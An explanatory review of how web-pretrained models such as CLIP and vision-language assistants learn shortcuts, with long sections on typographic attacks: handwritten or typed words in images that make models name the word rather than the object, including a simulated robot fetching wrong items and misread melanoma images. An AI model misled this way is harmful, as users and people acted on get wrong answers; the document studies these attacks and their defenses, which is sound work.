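# Spurious correlations and biases that AI models inherit from web-scale pretraining data

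## How a model trained on web data acquires shortcuts

Most large AI models for text and images start with web-scale pretraining, in which they train on hundreds of millions or billions of examples that developers collect from the web without a specific use in mind. People then apply the model to tasks it was not trained for, such as sorting wildlife photographs or answering questions about a contract. Most of what the model learned in pretraining is useful, but it also learned some regularities that held on web pages and fail elsewhere. A model that relies on those regularities can do well on ordinary tests and still make systematic mistakes.

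### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) works through a standard teaching example in detail: a classifier that must tell cows from camels. People mostly photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so in a typical set of training photos, a green background goes with the label "cow" and a yellow one with "camel". A classifier that relied only on the background would do well on similar photos but would label a cow on a beach a camel.

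The link between grass and "cow" is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not define the answer and can fail elsewhere. The rule "green means cow" is a shortcut, a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

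Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for any correlation that is not causal. The correlation between the tides and the brightness of the night is spurious in this sense because the moon drives both, yet brightness would still be a fair predictor of the tide. Bell and Wang reviewed machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, held on new data, would be used by a person, or did harm. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something an analyst thinks should not matter. The analyst has to decide this case by case, because a correlation that is sound knowledge in one task can be a fault in another.

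### Why the training data does not settle the rule

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate these pictures perfectly: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule, and the network learned position. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

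The general name for this is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

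In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On normal test photos, the copies had nearly identical accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Pretraining on more data did not remove this variation. Another 30 models, all built from the same network pretrained on 300 million images, were far more accurate on damaged photos, but their accuracy still varied about 19 times as much on photos with altered contrast as on clean ones.

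The same happened with text. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times with different random seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated professions with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

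Other shortcuts arise because a cue carries real information in the training data, so the most accurate model for that data has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call these shortcuts structural. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, but the classifier was meant to be used before any doctor had drawn them.

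Ordinary training also favours the cue because it minimises the average error over all examples. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that a model will prioritise a cue that correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the intended feature. If 95 out of 100 cows stood on grass, identifying cows by the grass would produce only five errors. Average test accuracy can also hide this reliance on the cue, so researchers often report worst-group accuracy. They sort the test images by both class and cue (water birds over water, water birds over land and so on) and give the accuracy for the group where the model does worst.

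### What pretraining on the web might fix

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, gives a good argument that broad pretraining should help. A model that never trained on a particular test collection should not be able to exploit quirks that hold only in that collection. Consistent with this, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on altered or re-collected versions of it.

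The same paper acknowledges in a footnote that the model can still exploit spurious correlations that the pretraining data and the test data share. This exception is large, because if polar bears appear on snow across the web, they will also appear on snow in most test sets assembled from the web, and a model that uses the shortcut will score well. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers designed the altered ImageNet tests around the mistakes of models trained on ImageNet. Such tests can miss correlations peculiar to LAION, the public collections of web images and captions on which many open models train.

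A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help either. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts do not vanish when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. The two origins of shortcuts suggest why. More varied examples can help when several rules fit the training data equally well. With enough cows on beaches, for example, a model that relies on grass to recognize cows starts to make errors. But if a cue does help predict what a web page contains, adding more pages of the same kind only strengthens the link.

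### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. To cover many subjects, Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. This evens out what the captions mention but not the backgrounds of the images.

The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, which the model then scales to length one. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and for vectors of length one that is simply their dot product. Training takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 in CLIP's case) and pushes the similarity of each true pair up and that of all the mismatched pairs down. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $v_i$ for the vector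 of its caption, and $s$ for a scale factor that the model learns and the developers cap at 100. The quantity to minimise, the contrastive loss, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $i$. Models that learn by bringing the vectors of images and their captions together in this way are called CLIP-type models.

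Anything in an image that helps the model pick out the matching caption among 32,768 lowers the loss, whether it is the animal, the snow behind it, or a word printed on a sign. The loss has no term for why the image and caption match. Reliance on printed words makes typographic attacks possible, in which a misleading written word overrides the object.

To classify images, a user writes a short description of each class, typically "a photo of a cow", and the text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors $w_1,\dots,w_K$. An image with vector $u$ then belongs to class $k$ with probability

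$$p(k)=\frac{e^{s\,u\cdot w_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{s\,u\cdot w_m}}.$$

This formula, the softmax, turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The procedure is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the task.

A small change in cosine similarity can change the model's answer. Suppose a photo of a cow has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a cow" and 0.25 with "a photo of a camel". At a scale of 100, the scores are 27 and 25, so the odds are $e^{2}$, or about 7.4 to 1, in favor of cow. That gives cow a probability of 88% and camel 12%. Now suppose a sandy background raises the camel cosine by 0.03, to 0.28, while the cow remains just as visible. The scores become 27 and 28, and the model labels the photo a camel with 73% probability.

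A cue can add directly to the score for a class. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that the image vector in one common type of CLIP is a sum of contributions from the encoder's layers and their attention heads, which are small units that move information between parts of the input. The score for a class is therefore also a sum of separate terms. In a picture of a water bird over land, a head that responds to land can raise the score for "land bird" while a head that responds to the bird lowers it.

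### Memory and prompt in language models

A language model trains on text alone, and its task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the loss is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually follows. Facts get into the model this way. A model that has processed many sentences about Seattle's landmarks can complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" correctly, and the only place it can have kept the answer is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

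In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the internal states that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, uses to recall facts. They ran each of 1,000 factual statements through the model once normally, once with noise garbling the subject's name, and then several more times with the same noise but a single internal state restored to its value from the normal run. If restoring a state brought back the right answer, that state mattered. Apart from the final steps before the output, the strongest effects came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network as it processed the end of the subject's name. These layers handle each position in the text separately. By changing the weights of one such layer, they could make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

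That fits an earlier description in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which one matrix of a feed-forward layer holds keys to compare with the input and a second holds the values to return. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen models store facts more in their attention modules.

Models recall something better the more often it appeared in their training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of them. Across 16 models of known size, the number of weights and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. The count of published works is only a stand-in for how often a topic appeared in the training data, but the trend agrees with earlier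 work on rare facts.

A model can also get facts from its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests models on prompts that first state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" is the memorized answer and "London" is the in-context answer. A model's memorized prior is what it expects from its training data before it considers the current input, and a prompt that states something different creates a knowledge conflict.

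The association between Poland and Warsaw is true, but it can still be a spurious correlation when the task is to report what a document states. The association does not define the answer to that task, so a model that follows it has taken a shortcut. Fouilhé and colleagues describe a case where the model should follow the prompt. Its training data ended before the 2026 World Cup final, so it names Argentina as champions, but a user can supply the news that Spain beat Argentina. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which someone plants false information in a prompt and the memorized answer is safer.

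### Assistants that take images

A vision-language assistant is a language model that also takes images and answers in text; papers call it a VLM, LVLM or MLLM. In a common design, an image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. A connecting layer converts these into vectors like those the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors and the user's question and predicts the answer token by token. According to Wang and colleagues, developers typically build these assistants on CLIP or train them with it.

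Shortcuts can therefore enter through either the image encoder or the language model. If the encoder gives nearly the same vectors to two different pictures, the language model has little information to distinguish them. Even when the encoder captures the relevant detail, the language model may have memorized such a strong prior about the subject that it gives the usual answer based on the question alone.

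### How to show that a model uses a shortcut

The clearest evidence that a model relies on a cue comes from changing only that cue in an input and checking whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues call such tests contrastive evaluations. Veitch and colleagues require that $f(X(z))=f(X(z'))$, where $f$ is the model and $X(z)$ is the input with the cue set to $z$. One of their examples replaces "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review, which should not change the predicted sentiment. If the prediction does change, the cue is responsible, because nothing else differs between the two inputs.

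Photographs are harder to edit so neatly, and an edited picture may confuse a model just because it looks wrong. Researchers can instead compare a group of real photos in which cue and class agree with a group in which they conflict. Wang and colleagues do this with photos of the same kind of animal on usual and unusual backgrounds. These photos are unedited, but the groups may differ in more than the cue. A polar bear on grass might be farther from the camera than one on snow, or in a different pose. A gap between groups is therefore weaker evidence than a changed answer within an edited pair, and using both methods is better than using either alone.

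A model that fails when a cue conflicts with the correct answer may be relying on the cue, or it may be unable to do the task. If it also fails when the cue and answer agree, inability is the likelier explanation. Success on those inputs is still ambiguous, because a model that sorted water birds from land birds by background alone would get every agreeing picture right. Testing the model on inputs without the cue, such as birds against a plain background, helps distinguish the two explanations. If it does well on these but fails when the cue conflicts, it can do the task, but the cue is overriding that ability.

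Wrong answers also help show whether a model is relying on a shortcut, because a shortcut leads to the particular answer that the cue suggests, while a weak model's errors vary. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code-writing models, uses this difference in its scoring. It first records a model's answer to the question alone, then adds a contradicting context and classifies each reply as the memorized answer, the in-context answer or something else. With the third category, the study avoids counting other failures as reliance on memory.

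A model can also seem to read carefully when it simply doesn't know the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some smaller models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a different one. But when the prompt contained no conflicting name, the GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights still recalled none of the authors, so they had no memorized answer for the prompt to override. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled 85% or more of capitals and official languages, so false prompts on those topics did conflict with what the models had memorized.

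A model can also pick up a shortcut from the smaller dataset used to adapt it to a task, so a shortcut in an adapted model wasn't necessarily inherited from pretraining. Zero-shot tests rule out this other source because they use the model without adapting it. Yeo and colleagues therefore chose image tests on which CLIP was biased before any further training. They left out CelebA, a popular set of celebrity faces, because CLIP showed no significant gender bias on it at that stage.

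## Written words that override the object in an image

CLIP learned to read text in images as a by-product of matching images with captions, which often repeat that text. When people use CLIP to identify objects, a word in the image can affect its answer more than the object next to it.

### How researchers discovered that CLIP reads

According to the contributor notes in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), Alec Radford, who developed CLIP at OpenAI, was the first to notice that the model was learning to read. When it emerged that CLIP was also using text to classify images, Radford proposed trying to mislead it with text, and Chelsea Voss ran the tests that confirmed that this worked.

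The study examined individual neurons in one of CLIP's image encoders. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes from its input, and it responds to an image when that number is high. OpenAI's announcement describes a neuron that responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Some neurons combined concepts in offensive ways, for example by linking the Middle East with terrorism, and other combinations made the model easy to fool. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so the researchers could get CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to the picture.

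Handwritten words can also override the object in an image, so anyone with pen and paper can carry out this kind of typographic attack. In the best-known example, CLIP correctly classified an apple as a Granny Smith. After researchers taped a handwritten label reading "iPod" to the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty.

A correct label also has a strong effect. In an experiment that the Alignment Newsletter summarized in 2021, Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the right class name to every test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Relying on the writing therefore works very well when labels are correct, as they usually are on the web.

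### The objection that CLIP represents both

Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, cautioned against saying that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod. The picture contains both an apple and a note with "iPod" written on it. CLIP may well represent both, but zero-shot classification makes it choose a single class name, and none of the options describes an apple with a note on it. Gwern Branwen replied that the problem was already solved and pointed to demonstrations that used better-worded descriptions. Shah agreed that better wording greatly reduced the errors, and took this as evidence that CLIP represents the apple and the note separately.

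Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *Dyslexify*. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class on each. They then trained one set of linear probes on the model's internal states to predict the object, and another set to predict the written word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict one property from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. If it succeeds, the network represents that property in an accessible form.

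The probes used only the class token, an extra position in the image encoder that collects information from the small squares of the image. Its final state becomes the image vector. At the last layer, the word probes were more than 99% accurate in every model. The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer, so the writing had not erased the information about the object.

A method for preventing the attacks supports the same conclusion. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and learned a single new vector. The text encoder treats this vector as an extra word in front of the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". To train it they used pairs of images, an original and a copy with the wrong class name written on it, and minimized

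$$L=L_0+3L_1,$$

where $L_0$ penalizes wrong answers on the altered copies and $L_1$ penalizes any change in CLIP's answers on the originals. Average accuracy on three sets of photographs with real misleading labels rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. On ten ordinary test sets it slipped from 61.6% to 60.9%.

The image vectors were the same before and after, so the additional correct answers must come from information about the object that the vectors already contained and that ordinary class descriptions failed to pick up. Shah's objection holds as a claim about what CLIP represents. It is less of a defense of CLIP as a classifier, because more than a third of the answers were wrong even with the learned prefix, and a user who wants to know what the object is gets the word instead.

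### Measuring the effect with handwritten notes

Early collections of real attack photographs were small. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger one, with 1,162 photographs that nine people took with different phones. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The collection covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases, some relevant to driving ("pedestrian", "no left turn").

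Each photograph has two edited versions. In the clean version, the researchers painted over the writing in the color of the note, leaving a blank note. In the synthetic version, they typed the word back onto the note in a standard font. The clean version makes this a well-controlled test because it differs from the original photograph only in the writing.

The models chose between two answers, the name of the object and the word on the note. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and every error means the model chose the written word. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than with the blank note, and 36 points lower with the typed word.

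| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% | −65.4 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% | −61.2 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 (trained on LAION-2B) | 99.4% | 70.9% | −28.5 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (Google) | 99.2% | 81.4% | −17.8 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | −39.1 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | −40.9 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | −14.1 |
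| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | −8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | −2.7 |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336, a large encoder that splits a 336-pixel image into 14-pixel squares, did much worse than chance. It chose the written word over the object in about two thirds of the photographs, but made almost no mistakes when the note was blank.

These results also cast doubt on better prompt wording as a solution. Westerhoff and colleagues averaged the text vectors of 32 phrases, among them "a photo of a clock" and "a drawing of a clock", instead of using bare class names, and OpenAI's models still chose the written word over the object most of the time. Descriptions that explicitly mention a note might do better, but a user would have to know in advance that the picture contained one.

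Thirteen of the 99 models were practically immune to the attack, with accuracy changing by less than two points. They were also the weakest models in the test, and none reached 92% with the blank note, while all the others scored above 94%. These thirteen had trained on the fewest examples and had probably not learned to read. The other 86 models lost about 30 points on average. Additional pretraining seems to have taught them both to read and to rely on written words when identifying objects.

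Among models that could read, results depended on the training data and on the size of the squares into which an encoder cuts the image, but not clearly on the number of weights. A ViT-B encoder trained on LAION-2B scored 74.7% with 32-pixel squares and 69.2% with 16-pixel squares, perhaps because smaller squares preserve more of the shapes of letters. Larger notes also lowered scores more than smaller ones.

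Most research on typographic attacks uses typed words because they are easier to produce. Westerhoff and colleagues consider them a good substitute for handwriting, and their data mostly support this for individual photographs. Among CLIP-type models with more than 90% accuracy on versions of the photographs without the added word, the handwritten and typed words led to the same outcome about 85% of the time. When the outcomes differed, the typed word was nearly always the one that fooled the model, so tests with typed words somewhat overstate the danger from handwriting.

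### Assistants that can answer in sentences

Vision-language assistants are a fairer test of Shah's objection because they can be asked an explicit question. Westerhoff and colleagues asked twelve of them, "What entity is depicted in the image?" and offered the object and the written word as options. A sticky note that says "taxi" does not depict a taxi, so the wrong answer is much harder to defend. Several assistants still chose the word in 40% or more of the photographs.

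The LLaVA models in the test all use OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336 as their image encoder, which scored only 33.9% as a classifier. Accuracy was 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The larger language model evidently made better use of the encoder's output, but it came from a different model family than the smaller ones, so its size may not be the only reason.

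Larger models do not reliably do better. LLaVA did not improve between 7 and 13 billion weights. The score of Google's Gemma 3 fell from 58.1% at 4 billion weights to 52.0% at 12 billion, then rose to 81.7% at 27 billion. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion weights, did worse than the 34-billion LLaVA.

Two simple remedies failed. Adding the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made little difference. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with an encoder that had lost only 25 points as a classifier, instead of 65. It scored 45.5% on the handwritten notes, against 54.7% for the original, and also did worse on the clean versions of the same images. The researchers trained only one small model this way and did not tune its training settings, so the result is weak evidence about whether a sturdier encoder could help in a carefully trained assistant.

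By 2026, the sticky notes were easy for some assistants. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) report in *QuISE* that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of the handwritten SCAM questions correctly, while InternVL3.5, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered 78.7% correctly. They also tested harder attacks, in which an assistant writes misleading text to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini answered 54.8% of these correctly, Qwen2.5-VL 17.1% and InternVL3.5 4.5%.

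Difficult questions can't account for scores that low. Without the misleading text, Qwen2.5-VL and another open model, LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 88.9% on equal samples from three attack collections. They must therefore have scored at least about 67% on the composed collection, even if they were perfect on the other two. With the text, they scored 17.1% and 11.3% on the full set.

Lu and colleagues used the same samples to test whether the models respond to the text's meaning or just to visual clutter. With the misleading text, average accuracy was 57.1%. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the text's appearance but not its meaning raised accuracy to only 64.6%, while erasing the text or changing what it said raised it to 86.6%. In a further comparison, words unrelated to the question did little harm, so text seems to mislead an assistant mainly when it could serve as an answer.

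Some assistants released in 2026 are vulnerable on other tasks. The 2026 paper *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, among others, could tell real images from fake ones. On one test set, writing a class label in the picture changed roughly a third to three fifths of their answers, depending on the model and on whether the picture was real. These figures don't show how the two models would do on SCAM, because telling a real photograph from a good fake is much harder than telling a clock from a taxi, and an assistant with little visual evidence may rely more on the writing.

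Written words can also mislead models about where a photograph was taken. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) found that when signs in a scene contradicted the rest of the picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text in 37.7% of cases when naming the country, and GPT-4o mini did so in 56.8%. However, a person might follow the signs too, since they are normally among the best clues to a photograph's location.

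There is also some evidence that assistants switch from the right answer to a wrong one late in their processing. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) examined prompts that paired an image, such as one of a red car, with a false description. In many of the failures, the middle layers favored the correct answer, but later layers favored the one in the text. The description was separate from the image, so the same may not be true of words within an image, such as those on a sticky note.

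### Robots and medical images

A wrong label matters more when another system acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that had to find an object and move it somewhere else. They placed stickers with the name of the requested object around the rooms. The attack worked in 67.8% of the 59 runs where they could attribute the outcome to the stickers, and in some runs the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored each label in a map of its surroundings, so an error persisted after the sticker was out of view.

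The experiment shows how such an error can spread through a robot's software, but not how often it would happen in homes. The robot's original object detector did not respond to writing, so the researchers added CLIP to it to make the test possible. They argue that this matches the design of other robots that rely on CLIP.

Hufe and colleagues tried the attack on WhyLesionCLIP, a CLIP-type model that can classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. On a set of melanoma images, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%.

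### Disabling the heads that carry the text

Hufe and colleagues' defense, Dyslexify, removes some of CLIP's ability to read. It grew out of the probe experiment, which showed that information about the object accumulated slowly over the whole depth of the encoder, while information about the written word appeared abruptly in the second half. The attention layers generally added information to the class token and the feed-forward layers tended to reduce it, so the researchers looked for particular attention heads that bring in the text.

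To find them, they put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little writing. They then measured how much of each head's attention went to that region. An attention head assigns a weight to each position it draws information from. Let $a_{h,t}(x)$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to square $t$ of image $x$ when it updates the class token, and let $W(x)$ be the squares that contain writing. With $P$ squares in the image, the typographic attention score is

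$$T_h=\sum_x \frac{\sum_{t\in W(x)}a_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{P}a_{h,t}(x)}.$$

Each fraction is the share of the head's attention to the image that falls on the text. In ViT-B, the smallest encoder, only a few heads had scores more than two standard deviations above the mean. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probes became accurate only after those layers.

The next step tests the heads one at a time, because a high score doesn't prove that a head contributes to the errors. Starting with the highest-scoring head, it switches off each one and measures accuracy on images with and without misleading text. If accuracy on the misleading images doesn't improve, the head is turned back on. If it does improve, the head stays off, provided that total accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by less than one percentage point. The search stops when switching off a head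 would break that limit or when ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

Switching off a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still passes information between the squares of the image, and none of the model's weights change. In ViT-B, the procedure selected 8 of 144 heads.

Hufe and colleagues then tested the causal role of these heads by varying how much attention they gave to the image. A head divides its attention between the squares of the image and the class token, and attention to the class token brings in nothing new from the picture. The researchers set the class token's share to $\alpha$ and rescaled the weights on the squares to add up to $1-\alpha$. For example, if a head gives 0.6 to the class token and 0.1 and 0.3 to two squares, setting $\alpha$ to 0.8 reduces the squares to 0.05 and 0.15. Raising $\alpha$ made the models assign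 more probability to the object and less to the written word, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

Even without any intervention, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to images that contain text. It also responded strongly to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, in which the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices.

The table gives results for five encoders. The first three percentage columns cover 100 ImageNet classes, and the last covers a reading test in which the model must match a picture of a word to the right entry in a short list.

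| Encoder | Heads switched off | Ordinary photos | Misleading text added | Misleading text, blurred instead | Reading words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
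| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

Dyslexify restored well over half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text. It also raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points on three collections of real photographs with handwritten labels. On the melanoma images, accuracy with misleading text recovered from 62.1% to 81.4%. The largest loss on ordinary images was 1.7 points, on a test of aircraft types.

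Neither Dyslexify nor Defense-Prefix is always better. On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better on two of the three collections of real photographs (71.0% against 62.2% on the largest), but on the third Defense-Prefix reached 82.8% and Dyslexify only 60.6%. Defense-Prefix changes only the class descriptions, so the image vectors remain usable for tasks that need the text in the image. But it requires training, and the researchers ran out of memory when they tried it on encoders larger than ViT-L.

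### What a model loses when it cannot read

The two smallest encoders lost about 30 points on the reading test after Dyslexify. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the usefulness of text. Classifying skin lesions may be such a case, but a model that helps someone find a product on a shelf needs to read the packaging.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a cruder method, which runs a text detector on each image and blurs any text it finds. It protected all five encoders better than Dyslexify did, by almost 11 points on ViT-G, and hardly affected ordinary photographs. The detector has to run on every new image, whereas Dyslexify alters the model once. Still, blurring looks like the stronger choice for someone who only wants correct labels. Dyslexify's value lies more in helping explain where the errors come from.

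Dyslexify also protects only the class token. Many assistants get their visual information from the squares of the image, where the text remains available. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore switched off the output of text-related heads for every square in several assistants' image encoders. The assistants then correctly answered more questions about pictures with misleading text.

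In November 2026, the same group published a way to make the intervention conditional in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. The method first records how strongly each text-related head normally contributes on images without writing, then suppresses a head only when its contribution is well above that level. Suppressing the heads on every image raised accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. The conditional version reduced that loss to almost nothing. But a strong response indicates only that the picture contains text, so the method cannot distinguish a misleading label from a useful one.

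Lu and colleagues tried to make that distinction with QuISE, which needs no access to the model's internals. The model first identifies any text in the image that might affect its answer to the question. QuISE then makes two copies of the image, replacing that text with a different irrelevant word in each, and puts the question to the model again for each copy. If the two answers match, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the original one. A question about the text itself should get inconsistent answers once the text has been replaced, so QuISE should keep the original answer in those cases.

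On Qwen2.5-VL, this raised accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 78.0%. The safeguard for legitimate reading worked only in part. The assistant kept about 80% of its usual score on questions that require reading, but it would have kept 40% with a single edited copy and no check for agreement.

Another approach is to tell the image encoder what to look for. An ordinary CLIP encoder produces the same vector for an image whatever the user wants to know, which is part of the ambiguity that Shah pointed out. The encoder in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) takes a written instruction with the image and can represent either the object or the text. When the researchers put a wrong class name in the middle of ImageNet photographs, an instruction to ignore text improved the encoder's accuracy.

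## Captions that repeat the text in their images

CLIP-type models learn to read because captions on the web often repeat the text in their images. The captions in LAION are alt text, which website owners attach to images for screen readers and search engines. The obvious alt text for a book cover, for example, is the title printed on it. A caption that repeats words from its image is called a parrot caption.

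### Counting the overlap

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B. The program found text in 54.6% of them. In about 61% of the images with text, the caption shared at least one word with the image. When the researchers sorted the images into 100 groups by visual similarity, every group included some images with text, so the text was not confined to posters and book covers.

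To measure the overlap, let $C$ be the set of different words in a caption and $T$ the set of words the program finds in the image. The overlap rate is

$$r=\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|},$$

the share of the caption's words that also appear in the image. Suppose a photo of a soap packet has the caption "Fresh Lemon Soap gift box", and the packet reads "Fresh Lemon Soap 100 g". Three of the caption's five words are on the packet, so the rate is 3/5, or 60%. The "100 g" makes no difference, because the formula divides by the number of caption words only. If the program misreads "Lemon" as "Lenon", the rate drops to 40%. Lin and colleagues therefore also calculated a fuzzy version that accepts words with slightly different spellings.

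Averaged over all captions, counting images without text as zero, the rate was 15.4% by exact match and 30.5% by fuzzy match. Exact matching misses words that the program misreads, while fuzzy matching can pair different words that look alike, such as "soap" and "soup". The true rate is probably between the two.

Neither rate shows whether the text is the only connection between an image and its caption. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7% of them, the text was the only part of the image that matched the caption. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched, as with a wine bottle labelled "vintage" and captioned "vintage wine". The sample is small, but it suggests that for about a fifth of LAION, a model can match the image to its caption only by reading the text.

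### What happens when the text is erased

A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its image and caption. To find out how much of that score comes from text in the image, Lin and colleagues erased the text from LAION images by filling it in from the surrounding pixels, then scored the pairs again with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The mean score of images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297.

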